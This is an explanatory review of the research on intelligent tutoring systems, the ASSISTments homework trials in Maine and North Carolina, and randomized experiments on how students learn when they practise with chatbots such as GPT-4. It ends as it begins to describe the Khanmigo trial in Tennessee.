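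This supports the view that a test's content matters. Sales and colleagues did the same analysis for ASSISTments, an online homework program that gives hints and immediate feedback, and linked the test questions to the mathematics standards students had practiced. They expected larger gains where students had practiced more, but found little or no relationship. One may still exist, because the links relied on subjective judgments and contained errors, and practice in one skill can improve others. Even with a record of every problem each student attempted, it is hard to establish that a test measured what the software taught.

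### Small studies, missing studies and developers

Small studies report larger gains. Kulik and Fletcher's average was 0.78 SD for studies with up to 80 participants, 0.53 for those with 81 to 250, and 0.30 for larger ones. They found no effect of size when they compared only studies with the same type of test, and suggest that the type of test explains the difference. But size and type of test were closely related, and only nine evaluations used standardized tests, which is too few to separate the two effects convincingly.

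The reviewer's choice of weights therefore makes a real difference. Most meta-analyses calculate

average effect = Σ(weight × effect) / Σ(weight).

A fixed-effect analysis weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, because it assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies, so it uses 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. Adding τ² makes the weights more equal. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the largest study had 9,840 students and the smallest had 24. The largest would get nearly 750 times the weight of the smallest in a fixed-effect analysis and about five times the weight in a random-effects analysis.

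Kulik and Fletcher gave every study equal weight in their main analysis because they didn't want a few big trials of Cognitive Tutor to decide the result. Random-effects weights lowered their average from 0.62 to 0.50 SD on the same measure. Equal weighting is defensible for describing the range of systems researchers have built. But the large trials deserve more influence when predicting a school district's results, because they most resemble what a district would do.

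The averages may also be too high because some failed trials were never published. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of 0.30 SD in journal articles and −0.01 SD in other reports, before adjusting for differences between the two groups of studies. Kulik and Fletcher found a smaller gap, with 0.67 SD in journal articles and 0.46 SD in other reports. Neither gap measures publication bias alone, because many of the large trials with standardized tests appeared in government reports instead of journals.

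Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also estimated how many studies were missing. Without publication bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If there are too few low results, the trim and fill method adds imaginary studies to balance the high ones. Adding them lowered the random-effects average from 0.09 to 0.03 SD for unadjusted results, and from 0.01 to −0.09 for adjusted ones. They judged the bias to be minor, but the changes are large relative to the original averages.

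Ma and colleagues instead calculated that it would take 656 missing studies with zero effect to reduce their average to a trivial 0.05 SD, and concluded that publication bias was not a serious threat. This is reassuring about whether tutoring systems have any effect, but much less so about its size. By similar arithmetic, about 36 such studies would cut the average by a quarter, and fewer would be enough if some had found harm.

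The influence of developers is harder to estimate. Kulik and Fletcher point out that a program's developers or supporters may write the local tests, but did not record who conducted each evaluation. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper did not compare developers' studies with independent ones either, but they found larger effects in studies shorter than a school year, averaging 0.26 SD before adjustment, compared with −0.01 in longer ones. They suggest that researchers were usually much less involved in how schools used the software in the longer studies. Short studies also tended to be smaller and to use local tests, so the difference could have several causes.

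Developers sometimes report poor results for their own systems. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included five samples from Carnegie Learning's early reports on its Cognitive Tutor, with effects of 0.45, 0.00, −0.23, −0.24 and −0.66 SD. These figures don't adjust for differences between the groups, and Kulik and Fletcher rejected some of the reports for that reason.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The two largest effects in Kulik and Fletcher's review, 1.97 and 3.18 SD, come from evaluations of the Digital Tutor, which the US defense research agency DARPA developed to train Navy information systems technicians. Each evaluation compared Digital Tutor graduates with graduates of the Navy's classroom course, which was more than twice as long. If scores followed a bell curve, the larger effect would put the average Digital Tutor graduate above 99.9% of the classroom graduates.

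| | First evaluation (2011) | Second evaluation (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates tested | 20 from each course | 12 from each course |
| Length of Digital Tutor course | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Length of classroom course | 17 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Tests of knowledge | Four-hour written test, half-hour oral exam before a board | Same |
| Practical tests | Two tests of individual problem solving | Troubleshooting in teams of three, on real requests for help |
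| Average effect (SD) | 1.97 | 3.18 |

Kulik and Fletcher class these as local tests, but the usual objection to narrow tests is weaker here. Both courses prepared sailors for the same job, and answering real requests for technical help is part of that job, so for the Navy such a test is closer to the outcome that matters than a standardized exam. Third parties wrote the tests, which makes the tests less likely to have favored the software.

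The size of the effect is much less certain. The second evaluation had only 24 participants, and its effect size of 3.18 is based on the standard deviation of the 12 classroom graduates. Kulik and Fletcher note that the spread of scores differed considerably between the groups in both evaluations, so using another standard deviation would have given a different effect size. They do not report what the Digital Tutor cost to build, which would matter to anyone hoping to repeat the result in schools.

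J. D. Fletcher of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who co-wrote the 2016 review, also conducted the first evaluation of the Digital Tutor and co-wrote the second. But he and Kulik treated the two results as outliers and, in most of their analyses, replaced them with a lower value. Removing both would reduce the review's mean from 0.65 to 0.57 SD and hardly change its median, so the Digital Tutor is not why their average is so much higher than Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's.

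## ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

An average across many tutoring systems is little help to a school in predicting whether one program's success would recur elsewhere. The US Department of Education funded research on this question for ASSISTments, a free homework website that Neil and Cristina Heffernan run at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. After students using it scored higher in mathematics in a randomized trial in Maine, researchers repeated the trial in North Carolina with a more varied group of students and less help from the developers.

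### What the software does

A teacher picks mathematics problems, often from the class's own textbook, and usually assigns the same set to everyone. Students work on paper and type in their answers, which the website immediately marks right or wrong. A student can then try again or ask for a hint or the answer. Some problems break down into smaller steps. For extra practice, teachers can assign "skill builders", sets of similar problems that end when the student has, for example, answered three in a row correctly. The program can retest the same skill one and two weeks later.

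The teacher's report is a grid with a row for each student and a column for each problem. It shows the percentage of correct answers to each problem and the most common wrong answers, so the teacher can spend class time on the problems most students missed. This is practical because all the students do the same homework. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that if 30 students each did 20 different problems, the teacher would have 600 to choose from.

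ASSISTments only loosely fits the definition of an intelligent tutoring system. Sales and colleagues call it one, but it mostly checks final answers, and the teacher chooses the problems. It judges mastery by a streak of correct answers, a much cruder measure than the Cognitive Tutor's running estimate for each skill. If it still works, students may gain a good deal from quick marking and better-informed teachers, without a detailed model of what each student knows.

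### The Maine trial

The early evidence came from three experiments that each lasted less than a week. The smallest had 28 students and found a gain of 0.6 SD on a test that the experimenter had helped write. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) tested ASSISTments over a full school year. The researchers chose Maine because the state already gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home, so the comparison students had the same equipment.

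The researchers paired schools of similar size and past achievement, then randomly chose one school in each pair to get ASSISTments. The other schools kept their existing homework practices and got the software two years later. Teachers in the ASSISTments schools attended three days of training, used the program for a practice year, and attended two more days before the year in which results were measured. A coach from the ASSISTments team visited their classrooms, usually three times a year. The analysis covered 2,850 students in 43 schools.

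At the end of seventh grade, students took the TerraNova, a standardized mathematics test that neither the researchers nor the developers had written. After adjustment for earlier scores and background, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 8.84 points higher than the comparison group, which averaged 682. The effect was 0.18 SD (p = 0.007), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.30. This is close to the Cognitive Tutor's effect in the better year of the RAND trial. Students used ASSISTments for an average of 14 hours, less than the 18 to 24 hours the researchers had expected.

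Students whose sixth-grade scores were at or below the median gained 0.29 SD, compared with 0.12 SD for the others, a statistically significant difference. Roschelle and colleagues suggest that stronger students may already have been managing their homework well without help.

The average gain of 8.84 points equals very different amounts of school time depending on the benchmark. On the test publisher's national norms, students gain an average of 11.7 points a year between the start of sixth grade and the start of ninth, so 8.84 points is three quarters of a year's progress. But the norms rise by only 8 points during seventh grade, which would make the same gain more than a full year's progress. *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024), published by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that later helped fund the North Carolina study, uses other national data and puts the gain at 60% of a year.

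The trial was strong, with few students dropping out, and in 2019 the What Works Clearinghouse accepted it without reservations. But it tested the software together with the training and coaching. Teachers used the reports to aim their lessons at what students needed, but according to SRI International's *ASSISTments Efficacy & Replication Studies*, it was unclear whether this produced the gain. Immediate feedback alone might have been enough. Separating the two would require a group of students who got the feedback but whose teachers never saw the reports.

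### What changed in North Carolina

More than nine in ten of the Maine students were White, and few other states had supplied laptops so widely. The developers themselves had also coached the teachers, which they could not do for every school in the country. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*, the funder's page on the second trial, describes how that trial deliberately changed both the population and the support. Researchers recruited 63 schools in 41 districts, and 48 of the schools received federal money for disadvantaged students. They again randomly assigned schools, gave teachers a practice year and compared the program with existing homework.

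| | Maine | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Schools analyzed | 43 | 63 |
| Students analyzed | 2,850 | 5,991 |
| White students | 93% | 58% |
| Main coach | A member of the developers' team | A local coach whom the developers trained |
| Use of the software | 14 hours over the year, on average | Typically 18 minutes a week |
| Main test | TerraNova, end of seventh grade | State test, end of eighth grade |
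| Effect (SD) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gains by earlier scores | Larger for weaker students | Possibly larger for stronger students |

The developers remained partly involved. They spent 128 hours training the local coach and helped run the first summer's workshops. The research teams also overlapped. Mingyu Feng, who led the second trial at the research organization WestEd, had co-written the Maine paper, and Neil Heffernan was one of her co-investigators.

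Students used the program lightly. The researchers had asked teachers to assign at least two 20-to-30-minute sessions a week, but The Hechinger Report puts typical use at 18 minutes a week. Maine's 14 hours would come to about 23 minutes a week over a 36-week year. Students in North Carolina also generally ignored the hints and skill builders, so any gains probably came from the simplest features.

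The comparison was also different. Feng, Weiser and Collins (2024) note in *Cost and Cost Effectiveness of ASSISTments Online Math Support* that many schools in the trial also used rival programs such as IXL and Khan Academy, and that ASSISTments may have replaced some of them. The researchers also advised comparison teachers who had no homework policy to assign at least 20 minutes of homework on three nights a week. Some comparison students may therefore have done more homework than they would have without the trial, which would make any benefit of ASSISTments harder to detect.

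### The pandemic and the delayed test

Schools closed in mid-March 2020, during the school year the trial was measuring. Only 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments kept using it remotely. North Carolina canceled the state test that the researchers had planned to use as their main measure of learning by the end of seventh grade, so they substituted an online test of readiness for eighth-grade mathematics.

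The What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference on the substitute test and gives no average for either group. Without an effect size, readers can't tell whether the program failed or the test was too imprecise to detect a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Students took the test during the closures, which probably made it less precise.

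The researchers had a second chance to measure the effect because Arnold Ventures had agreed before the pandemic to pay for another year. *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports how the same students did on the state test in spring 2021, at the end of eighth grade. Students from the ASSISTments schools averaged 535.13 and the others 534.33. The difference of 0.8 points is an effect of 0.10 SD (p = 0.011), and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.18 SD.

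A third of the original 9,073 students are missing from this result, in almost equal proportions from the two groups. Most of them were high achievers who took a high-school mathematics course in eighth grade and so sat a different exam. The researchers had planned to exclude these students, but doing so could still cause a bias, because schools chose students for that course after the program had ended. About 21% of the ASSISTments group and 22% of the comparison group took the different exam, so the ASSISTments schools may have kept a few more strong students in the analysis. The difference is about 70 students, and the analysis adjusted for sixth-grade scores, so it probably had little effect on the result.

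According to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents' Achievement*, a 2025 journal article by Feng, Brezack, Huang and Collins also reported that 21.5% of the ASSISTments students reached proficiency, compared with 15.8% of the others. That gap is surprisingly wide, because if scores followed a bell curve and every student gained 0.10 SD, the share would rise from 15.8% to only about 18%. One possible reason is that students near the proficiency line gained more than average. School leaders will find the percentages easier to understand, but the average difference is the safer guide to the program's overall effect.

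### What a test a year later adds

Students tested on the day a program ends may score higher partly because they are used to the software's questions. By spring 2021, the North Carolina students had moved on to new topics and the researchers had stopped supporting the program. A difference on a broad state test at that point is good evidence that some students knew more mathematics, and 0.10 SD is a respectable size for such a difference.

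A longer delay also gives other factors more time to affect the results. Most North Carolina schools taught remotely during 2020–21, and schools that already knew how to set and mark homework online may have coped better with the closures. In that case, the trial partly measured how well ASSISTments prepared schools for an emergency. Eighth-grade teachers were also free to use the website on their own. The number of teachers using it across the country grew from 800 to 20,000 in about two years, and the comparison schools got access in the summer of 2020. If both groups used it in eighth grade, the difference between them would have shrunk, but if mainly the original ASSISTments schools did, some of the "delayed" effect came from continued use.

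Students in the trial showed no clear gain at first but a significant one a year later, which is unusual because effects normally fade. Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper describes the later result as a sustained effect, but the trial never showed an earlier gain. Given what happened in Maine, there may well have been one.

### Whether the result replicated

Arnold Ventures counts the two trials as a successful replication and gives ASSISTments its highest rating, "Top Tier", which is for programs with sizable and sustained effects. Its summary states that the North Carolina study could not measure effects at the end of seventh grade. The summary does not mention the substitute test or its nonsignificant result.

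The trials agree reasonably well on the average effect. Both estimates are positive and statistically significant, and the difference between 0.18 SD in Maine and 0.10 SD in North Carolina could easily be due to chance. Some decline would also be expected in North Carolina, where use was lighter, the school year was interrupted and the test came later. Neither trial exactly replicates the other, because Maine measured an immediate gain on a broad test and North Carolina measured a lasting one.

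The finding about who benefits most did not replicate. In North Carolina, students with higher earlier scores seemed to gain more, but this result was not statistically significant and the analysis did not include the very strongest students. Students of color gained significantly more than White students, despite starting with lower scores. A district hoping to help its weakest students had good reason to choose ASSISTments after the first trial, but much less after the second.

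The researchers in both trials also tested only students whose teachers had already practiced with the software for a year. RAND reported both years for the Cognitive Tutor and found no gain in the first. A school probably will not see a gain of 0.18 SD, or even 0.10, in its first year with ASSISTments.

Feng, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) found in *Implementing and Evaluating ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support At large Scale* that students in North Carolina who used the program more had better results. The trials do not show that more use would bring larger gains, though, because diligent students do more homework on any system.

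### Cheaper support and a trial without results

The best argument for ASSISTments is its low cost. Feng, Weiser and Collins estimate that the North Carolina program cost $46.23 per student over two years, including training, coaching and website maintenance. They compare this with Saga's human tutoring, which had a similar delayed effect of 0.10 SD but cost thousands of dollars per student a year. Even if ASSISTments' true effect were near the bottom of its confidence interval, it would still be far better value than Saga.

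Nearly half of that cost was the local coach's work during the school year. The researchers estimated that dropping both the coach and the practice year would cut the price to $8.85, but the trial didn't test whether the gains would remain. *Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a program designed to be easier to expand, in which teachers met in an online group. The study ran from 2022 to 2024 and focused on rural schools with high needs. Instead of randomizing, the researchers matched each student with similar students elsewhere and averaged those students' scores to create a "virtual" comparison student.

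The North Carolina study found no overall difference on a standardized test, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's summary. Students who had started below the 50th percentile scored 0.10 SD higher than their matches. This is consistent with the Maine results on who benefits, but a gain in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an overall gain, and matching can't rule out differences between the schools. The lack of an average gain might be due to the online training, weaker use after the pandemic, or comparison students having similar software by then.

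A larger randomized trial was meant to test the program under routine conditions. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ASSISTments for Improving Math Achievement* describes a plan for a trial with 16,000 students in 80 schools across six states, run by the American Institutes for Research and funded by a $3.8 million award. The plan called for state test scores from spring 2019, before the pandemic, and from 2020. The award ended in June 2022, and the Institute's page lists no results.

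## Practising with a chatbot and then working without it

ASSISTments can show a student the answer to a single problem, but a general chatbot can do the whole assignment. A student who lets it may hand in excellent work and learn very little. Since 2023, researchers have therefore let students work with a chatbot and then tested them without it. In some of these experiments, the students did worse than classmates who had practised without AI. In others they did better, and in many there was no clear difference.

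### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) described it in a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about fifty classes, had four 90-minute mathematics sessions that together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

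At the start of each session, a teacher reviewed a topic that the class had already studied. The students then practiced on a set of problems and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both scores counted toward students' grades. The classes differed only in the help they had during practice:

- The comparison classes had their notes and textbook, and no computers.
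- The "GPT Base" classes had laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT's, running OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Hidden instructions gave the model the problem and told it to help the student solve it.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model and chat window, but the instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. They told the model to give hints and never the full solution.

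The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random. The researchers then used a computer program to divide the classes among the three conditions, because they had only 52 laptops and had to work around the timetable. Independent graders marked the papers.

| Average score | Notes and textbook | Plain chat (GPT Base) | Hint-giving tutor (GPT Tutor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any help provided | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
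| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Difference from comparison group on the exam (SD) | n/a | −0.19 | −0.01 |

Bastani and colleagues summarize these results in relative terms, as practice gains of 48% and 127% and an exam loss of 17%. In absolute terms, the students who had used plain chat lost 5.4 percentage points on a very hard exam. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.04 to 0.35 SD, so the harm could have been anywhere from trivial to severe.

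The hint-giving tutor prevented the loss but didn't raise exam scores, even though its users had more than doubled their practice scores. The confidence interval for its effect on exam scores runs from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, so a gain as large as Kraft's median for school programs, 0.10 SD, is unlikely.

### Copied answers and wrong answers

In the chat records, students using plain chat mostly asked for the answer, often in just those words, which may be why plain chat did harm. Students with the hint-giving tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with it. As the sessions went on, they increasingly tried the problem themselves or asked for a particular kind of help. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used plain chat as a "crutch".

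The researchers also considered whether GPT-4's mistakes had misled students. They asked the plain version for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in the reasoning and a few were in the arithmetic. Students with plain chat scored much lower on the practice problems that the model tended to get wrong. High school students should be able to catch bad arithmetic, but it lowered their practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, as one would expect if they were copying. However, faulty reasoning in the practice answers made no significant difference to their exam scores.

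The mistakes matter for anyone applying this result today, because later models make far fewer of them in school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation. If the model makes reasoning errors on a problem a fraction L of the time and arithmetic errors a fraction A of the time, then

effect of plain chat on the exam score = −0.035 − 0.029L − 0.099A,

where a perfect score is 1. At GPT-4's average error rates (L = 0.42, A = 0.08), this gives −0.055, which is almost exactly the loss in the table. With no errors it gives −0.035, or about −0.13 SD, and the margin of error then includes zero. A more accurate chatbot might therefore have done less harm. But the same method suggests that an error-free chatbot would have raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, as much as the hint-giving tutor did, so the gap between what students could do with help and without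 it would have been wider.

Unlike plain chat, the hint-giving tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, and the trial can't show which of these protected students. Students also took each exam in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the loss lasted.

### Undergraduates with the same study time

The chatbot in Contractor and Reyes's experiment was also a plain one, but the undergraduates who could use it learned more than those who couldn't. About half of the 211 students, at Middlebury College in Vermont in the spring of 2025, were allowed to use AI. This nearly always meant ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with no instructions to act as a tutor. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on the immediate test, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). A week later, their lead was 0.21 SD, just short of significance (p = 0.068), with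 a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD. On average, they got about a third of a question more right out of five on the first test, and 0.4 of a question more right out of ten on the second.

The later result is less precise, but it is easier to trust in one respect, because Contractor and Reyes found no rule-breaking in the second session. During the first test, about 4% of the comparison group and roughly one in six of the AI group broke the rules, counting both what proctors saw and what students later admitted. Leaving out the students who admitted it reduced the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Students hadn't known that there would be a second test, and none reported studying for it.

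The chat records again show that students used the tool in very different ways. A research assistant sorted the students who had used ChatGPT by whether it had mainly explained things to them, written for them, or done both. The table gives each group's lead over the comparison group in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay (with AI) | Later essay (without AI) | First test | Later test |
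|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 46 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Explaining and writing | 20 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 7 | 1.50 | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted by far the best essays, and a week later their advantage was gone. This fits the Turkish result well, but it is weak evidence because there were only seven such students. A language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in that group. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. The seven started out knowing more about their topics than the students who used it for explanations, answering 43% of questions correctly against 27%. They may also have cared less about learning the material, in which case they would have remembered less of it with or without AI.

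Contractor and Reyes set out the trade-off in a simple economic model. A student learns from reading and from writing, and works harder at both if a good essay depends on it. A chatbot that explains things makes the reading more productive. If the student hands over the essay as well, two kinds of learning disappear:

change in knowledge = gain from explanations − learning lost by not writing − part of the gain from explanations that is lost because the student reads less carefully.

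Students who write their own essays lose nothing through the last two terms. In the model, students who value knowledge less are more likely to have the chatbot write the essay, so comparing the two kinds of user can't isolate the effect of that choice. The positive average result means that the gains outweighed the losses among these students, in a laboratory where they had little else to do.

### Better exercises without more knowledge

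A third experiment found neither harm nor benefit. In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues, 2026), beginning programmers at the Technical University of Munich had 90 minutes to write a program that splits a sum into parts and computes them at the same time. Some had ChatGPT, which could supply complete answers. Others had Iris, the university's own AI tutor, which gave hints but not full solutions. The rest could use only ordinary websites.

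*Study Results*, a page by the Iris project, reports that students with ChatGPT averaged 72% on the exercise, students with Iris 58%, and students without AI 30%. The ChatGPT and Iris groups led the group without AI by 1.10 and 0.76 SD, which are very large differences by the standards of education research. But on a knowledge test without AI, all three groups had improved since the start of the session, and the differences between them were not significant. Contractor and Reyes calculated that the ChatGPT group gained 0.01 SD less than the group without AI, and the Iris group 0.07 SD less.

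The researchers began with 452 students and analyzed 275, after removing those who failed quality checks. Removing so many could have biased the comparison, but it probably doesn't explain the whole contrast between the exercise and the knowledge test, because the same students took both.

Contractor and Reyes describe an even larger gap in a 2023 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, who taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Those who could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, did 1.67 SD better during training than those who could not. On a test without Codex right afterward, they did no better than the others. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying existing code, but in such a small study this could be due to chance.

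Students' scores while using AI are therefore a poor surrogate measure of learning. Scores rose sharply in Turkey, at Middlebury and in Munich while students had the chatbot. On tests without it, the same students did worse than the comparison group in Turkey, better at Middlebury, and about equally well in Munich. Anderson's group had seen a milder version of this with the LISP tutor, whose explanations of errors improved students' practice but not their test scores.

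### Why the results differ

In a college physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems during class. Students learned more with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterward. The four experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What students did | What the comparison group had | Study time | Test without AI | Result for AI users |
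|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Practiced topics they had already studied | Notes and textbook | Part of a 90-minute class | Same session | Worse with plain chat, no change with hints |
| Middlebury College | Read and wrote about a new topic | Search engine, Wikipedia and library website | Up to 35 minutes | Same session and a week later | Better |
| Technical University of Munich | Wrote a program | Ordinary websites | 90-minute exercise | Same session | No change |
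| Physics course | Learned physics | Active-learning class | Chosen by the student | Immediately | Better |

The most popular explanation is how students use the tool, and some experiments support it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered students toward different uses of the same AI system, for example by having it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of the six, the steered students later did better than those who used the system freely, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The exceptions were the Munich experiment and a laboratory study at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students learned some Esperanto. Nottingham students who received written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores were no higher.

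These comparisons are between two ways of using AI. Turkish students who used the hint-giving tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used plain chat, but they only matched students who had a textbook. Good design can therefore prevent harm without making the tool better than what students had before.

Withholding answers doesn't always help, either. In their November 2026 evidence review at Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation right away scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may be what matters. Teachers had written the solutions and notes behind the hints in the Turkish experiment, whereas the AI generated the hints for Cao's students on its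 own.

The kind of task may also matter. The Turkish students already knew the topics and needed practice, which they missed when they copied an answer. The Middlebury students were reading about something unfamiliar, and a chatbot's explanation could give them facts they needed for the test. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has varied the kind of task while keeping everything else the same.

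Study time is another difference. At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent the same time on the assignment, about 33 minutes, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many students would use AI to finish sooner. According to Contractor and Reyes, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that the exam losses from AI among Chinese secondary students were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same. Fast finishers may differ from slow ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the saved time caused the losses.

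Walker and colleagues report that Rismanchian and colleagues found similar signs in the records of an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on text-based practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, but a cause that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as a general decline in effort, would not explain these differences.

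Less study time can't explain the loss in Turkey, because students there practiced in class and couldn't leave early. They could still have done less thinking in the same time.

These results depend on the comparison group, as did those of older tutoring systems. A chatbot should look better against a textbook than against a good class, so Kestin's gain over a class is more impressive than an equal gain over a textbook would be. The Munich comparison was also demanding, because students could search the web for explanations and sample code. But a weak alternative doesn't guarantee a good result for AI, since Turkish students with only notes and a textbook did better than those with plain chat.

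The delay before the test may matter too. Of the four experiments in the table, only Middlebury's had a later test. The gain there was smaller after a week, but not reliably so. An immediate test could also hide a benefit, as may have happened with Kazemitabaar's young programmers.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, tested whether the effect varied by subject, type of test, length of use, learning task or model version, and found no statistically significant differences. Studies that differ in one of these respects usually differ in others, so a real influence could easily go undetected. But without support from the meta-analysis, the explanations above rest mainly on a few individual experiments.

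### The average of 14 experiments

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Each study had to have at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and a test taken without AI. Their average includes the Turkish and Munich experiments but not their own, Kestin's or Strömberg's.

The interval describes the uncertainty about the average. Individual results varied far more, from a loss of 0.19 SD with plain chat in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 SD among engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. Before averaging across studies, Contractor and Reyes merged the results within each study, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The two Turkish results, one for plain chat and one for hints, therefore enter the average as a single loss of about 0.06 SD, which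 hides the difference between them.

Small studies again reported the largest gains. Seven of the 14 studies had fewer than 200 students, and every estimate above 0.34 SD came from those seven. Several were from medical and dental schools. One found a gain of 0.67 SD among 187 dental students who had access to ChatGPT as well as training videos while they practised operating skills. If small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published, the estimate of 0.19 SD is too high.

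Four of the studies had more than 500 students:

| Study | Students | Use of AI | Effect on tests without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 mathematics | 1,423 | Google's Gemini in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks | 0.26 |
| Turkey, high school mathematics | 839 | GPT-4 in four class sessions | −0.19 (plain chat), −0.01 (hints) |
| Nigeria, secondary school English | 759 | Microsoft Copilot in after-school classes | 0.24 on the study's test, 0.21 on the school exam |
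| Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | ChatGPT in one laboratory session | 0.04 (unrestricted), −0.12 (with written advice) |

Teachers guided the sessions in both of the clear successes. In Sierra Leone, they set the objectives, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work together. This guidance may be why students in these two trials learned more than those whom researchers left alone with a chatbot. If so, the trials measured the teachers' contribution as well as the chatbot's. The Nigerian classes took place after school, so some of the gain there may have come from extra time on English. The Nigerian result on the regular school exam is still impressive, because teachers had not written that exam for the experiment.

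The average of 0.19 SD is almost the same as the effect of ASSISTments in Maine and of Cognitive Tutor in the better year of the RAND trial, but it is weaker evidence that a school would benefit. The ASSISTments and Cognitive Tutor trials used broad tests at the end of a school year. Most of the chatbot experiments used narrow tests straight after a short period of study, where gains are usually larger, and Contractor and Reyes list a delayed test for only one of the 14.

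### The Stanford review

Walker and colleagues counted 52 papers published through June 2026 with strong causal evidence about generative AI in education, up from 20 in their March 2026 review. Forty-two examined tools for students and 12 examined tools for teachers, with some papers examining both. For the update, a language model sorted 868 new papers and identified 201 as randomized trials or similar studies. Researchers then read the 97 most promising and accepted 32. Most of the papers they searched were preprints, so the review may have missed strong studies that appeared only in journals.

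The researchers judged AI more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but they found no consistent benefit from either use. Several of the newer studies of tutoring tools found that students learned no more from them than from ordinary materials or practice websites. Most of the new studies tested university students. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, and the March review had found none.

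Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet that AI tools produce lasting gains in learning. In the American studies where a gain did persist, including Contractor and Reyes's, the follow-up test came between three days and a week later. In another of these studies, by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 high school students remembered more neuroscience from an interactive AI textbook than from an ordinary digital one. These delays are long enough to show that students hadn't merely held the material in mind until the end of the session, but far too short to show what happens over a school year, which is the period that matters for tools such as Khanmigo that schools buy for regular use.

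## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Sal Khan promoted Khanmigo in 2023 with Bloom's two-sigma curves, and it has since been tested in a two-year randomized trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports Khanmigo's effects on about 2,500 students who were behind in mathematics in the Hamilton County, Tennessee, school district, which includes Chattanooga. Oreopoulos and Low believe the trial is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools so far.

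### The remedial sessions

The district already gave extra mathematics sessions to students in grades 6 to 8 who scored below grade level. Groups of roughly four to eight students met for 25 to 40 minutes and were meant to meet every day. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades whose sessions would switch to practice on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with Khanmigo alongside. This gave 53 clusters, each made up of the remedial students in one grade of one school. The program went to 28 clusters, and the other 25 did not get it. The researchers left out another school because its staff had moved students between grades after the lottery, but the overall result was almost the same when they reconstructed that school's original groups and included them.

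Khan Academy chose exercises for each student using their latest scores on MAP, a standardized test that the district gives every term. A student who got stuck could open a chat with Khanmigo or click a suggested prompt. Khanmigo was configured to give hints, ask questions and withhold answers, like the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment.

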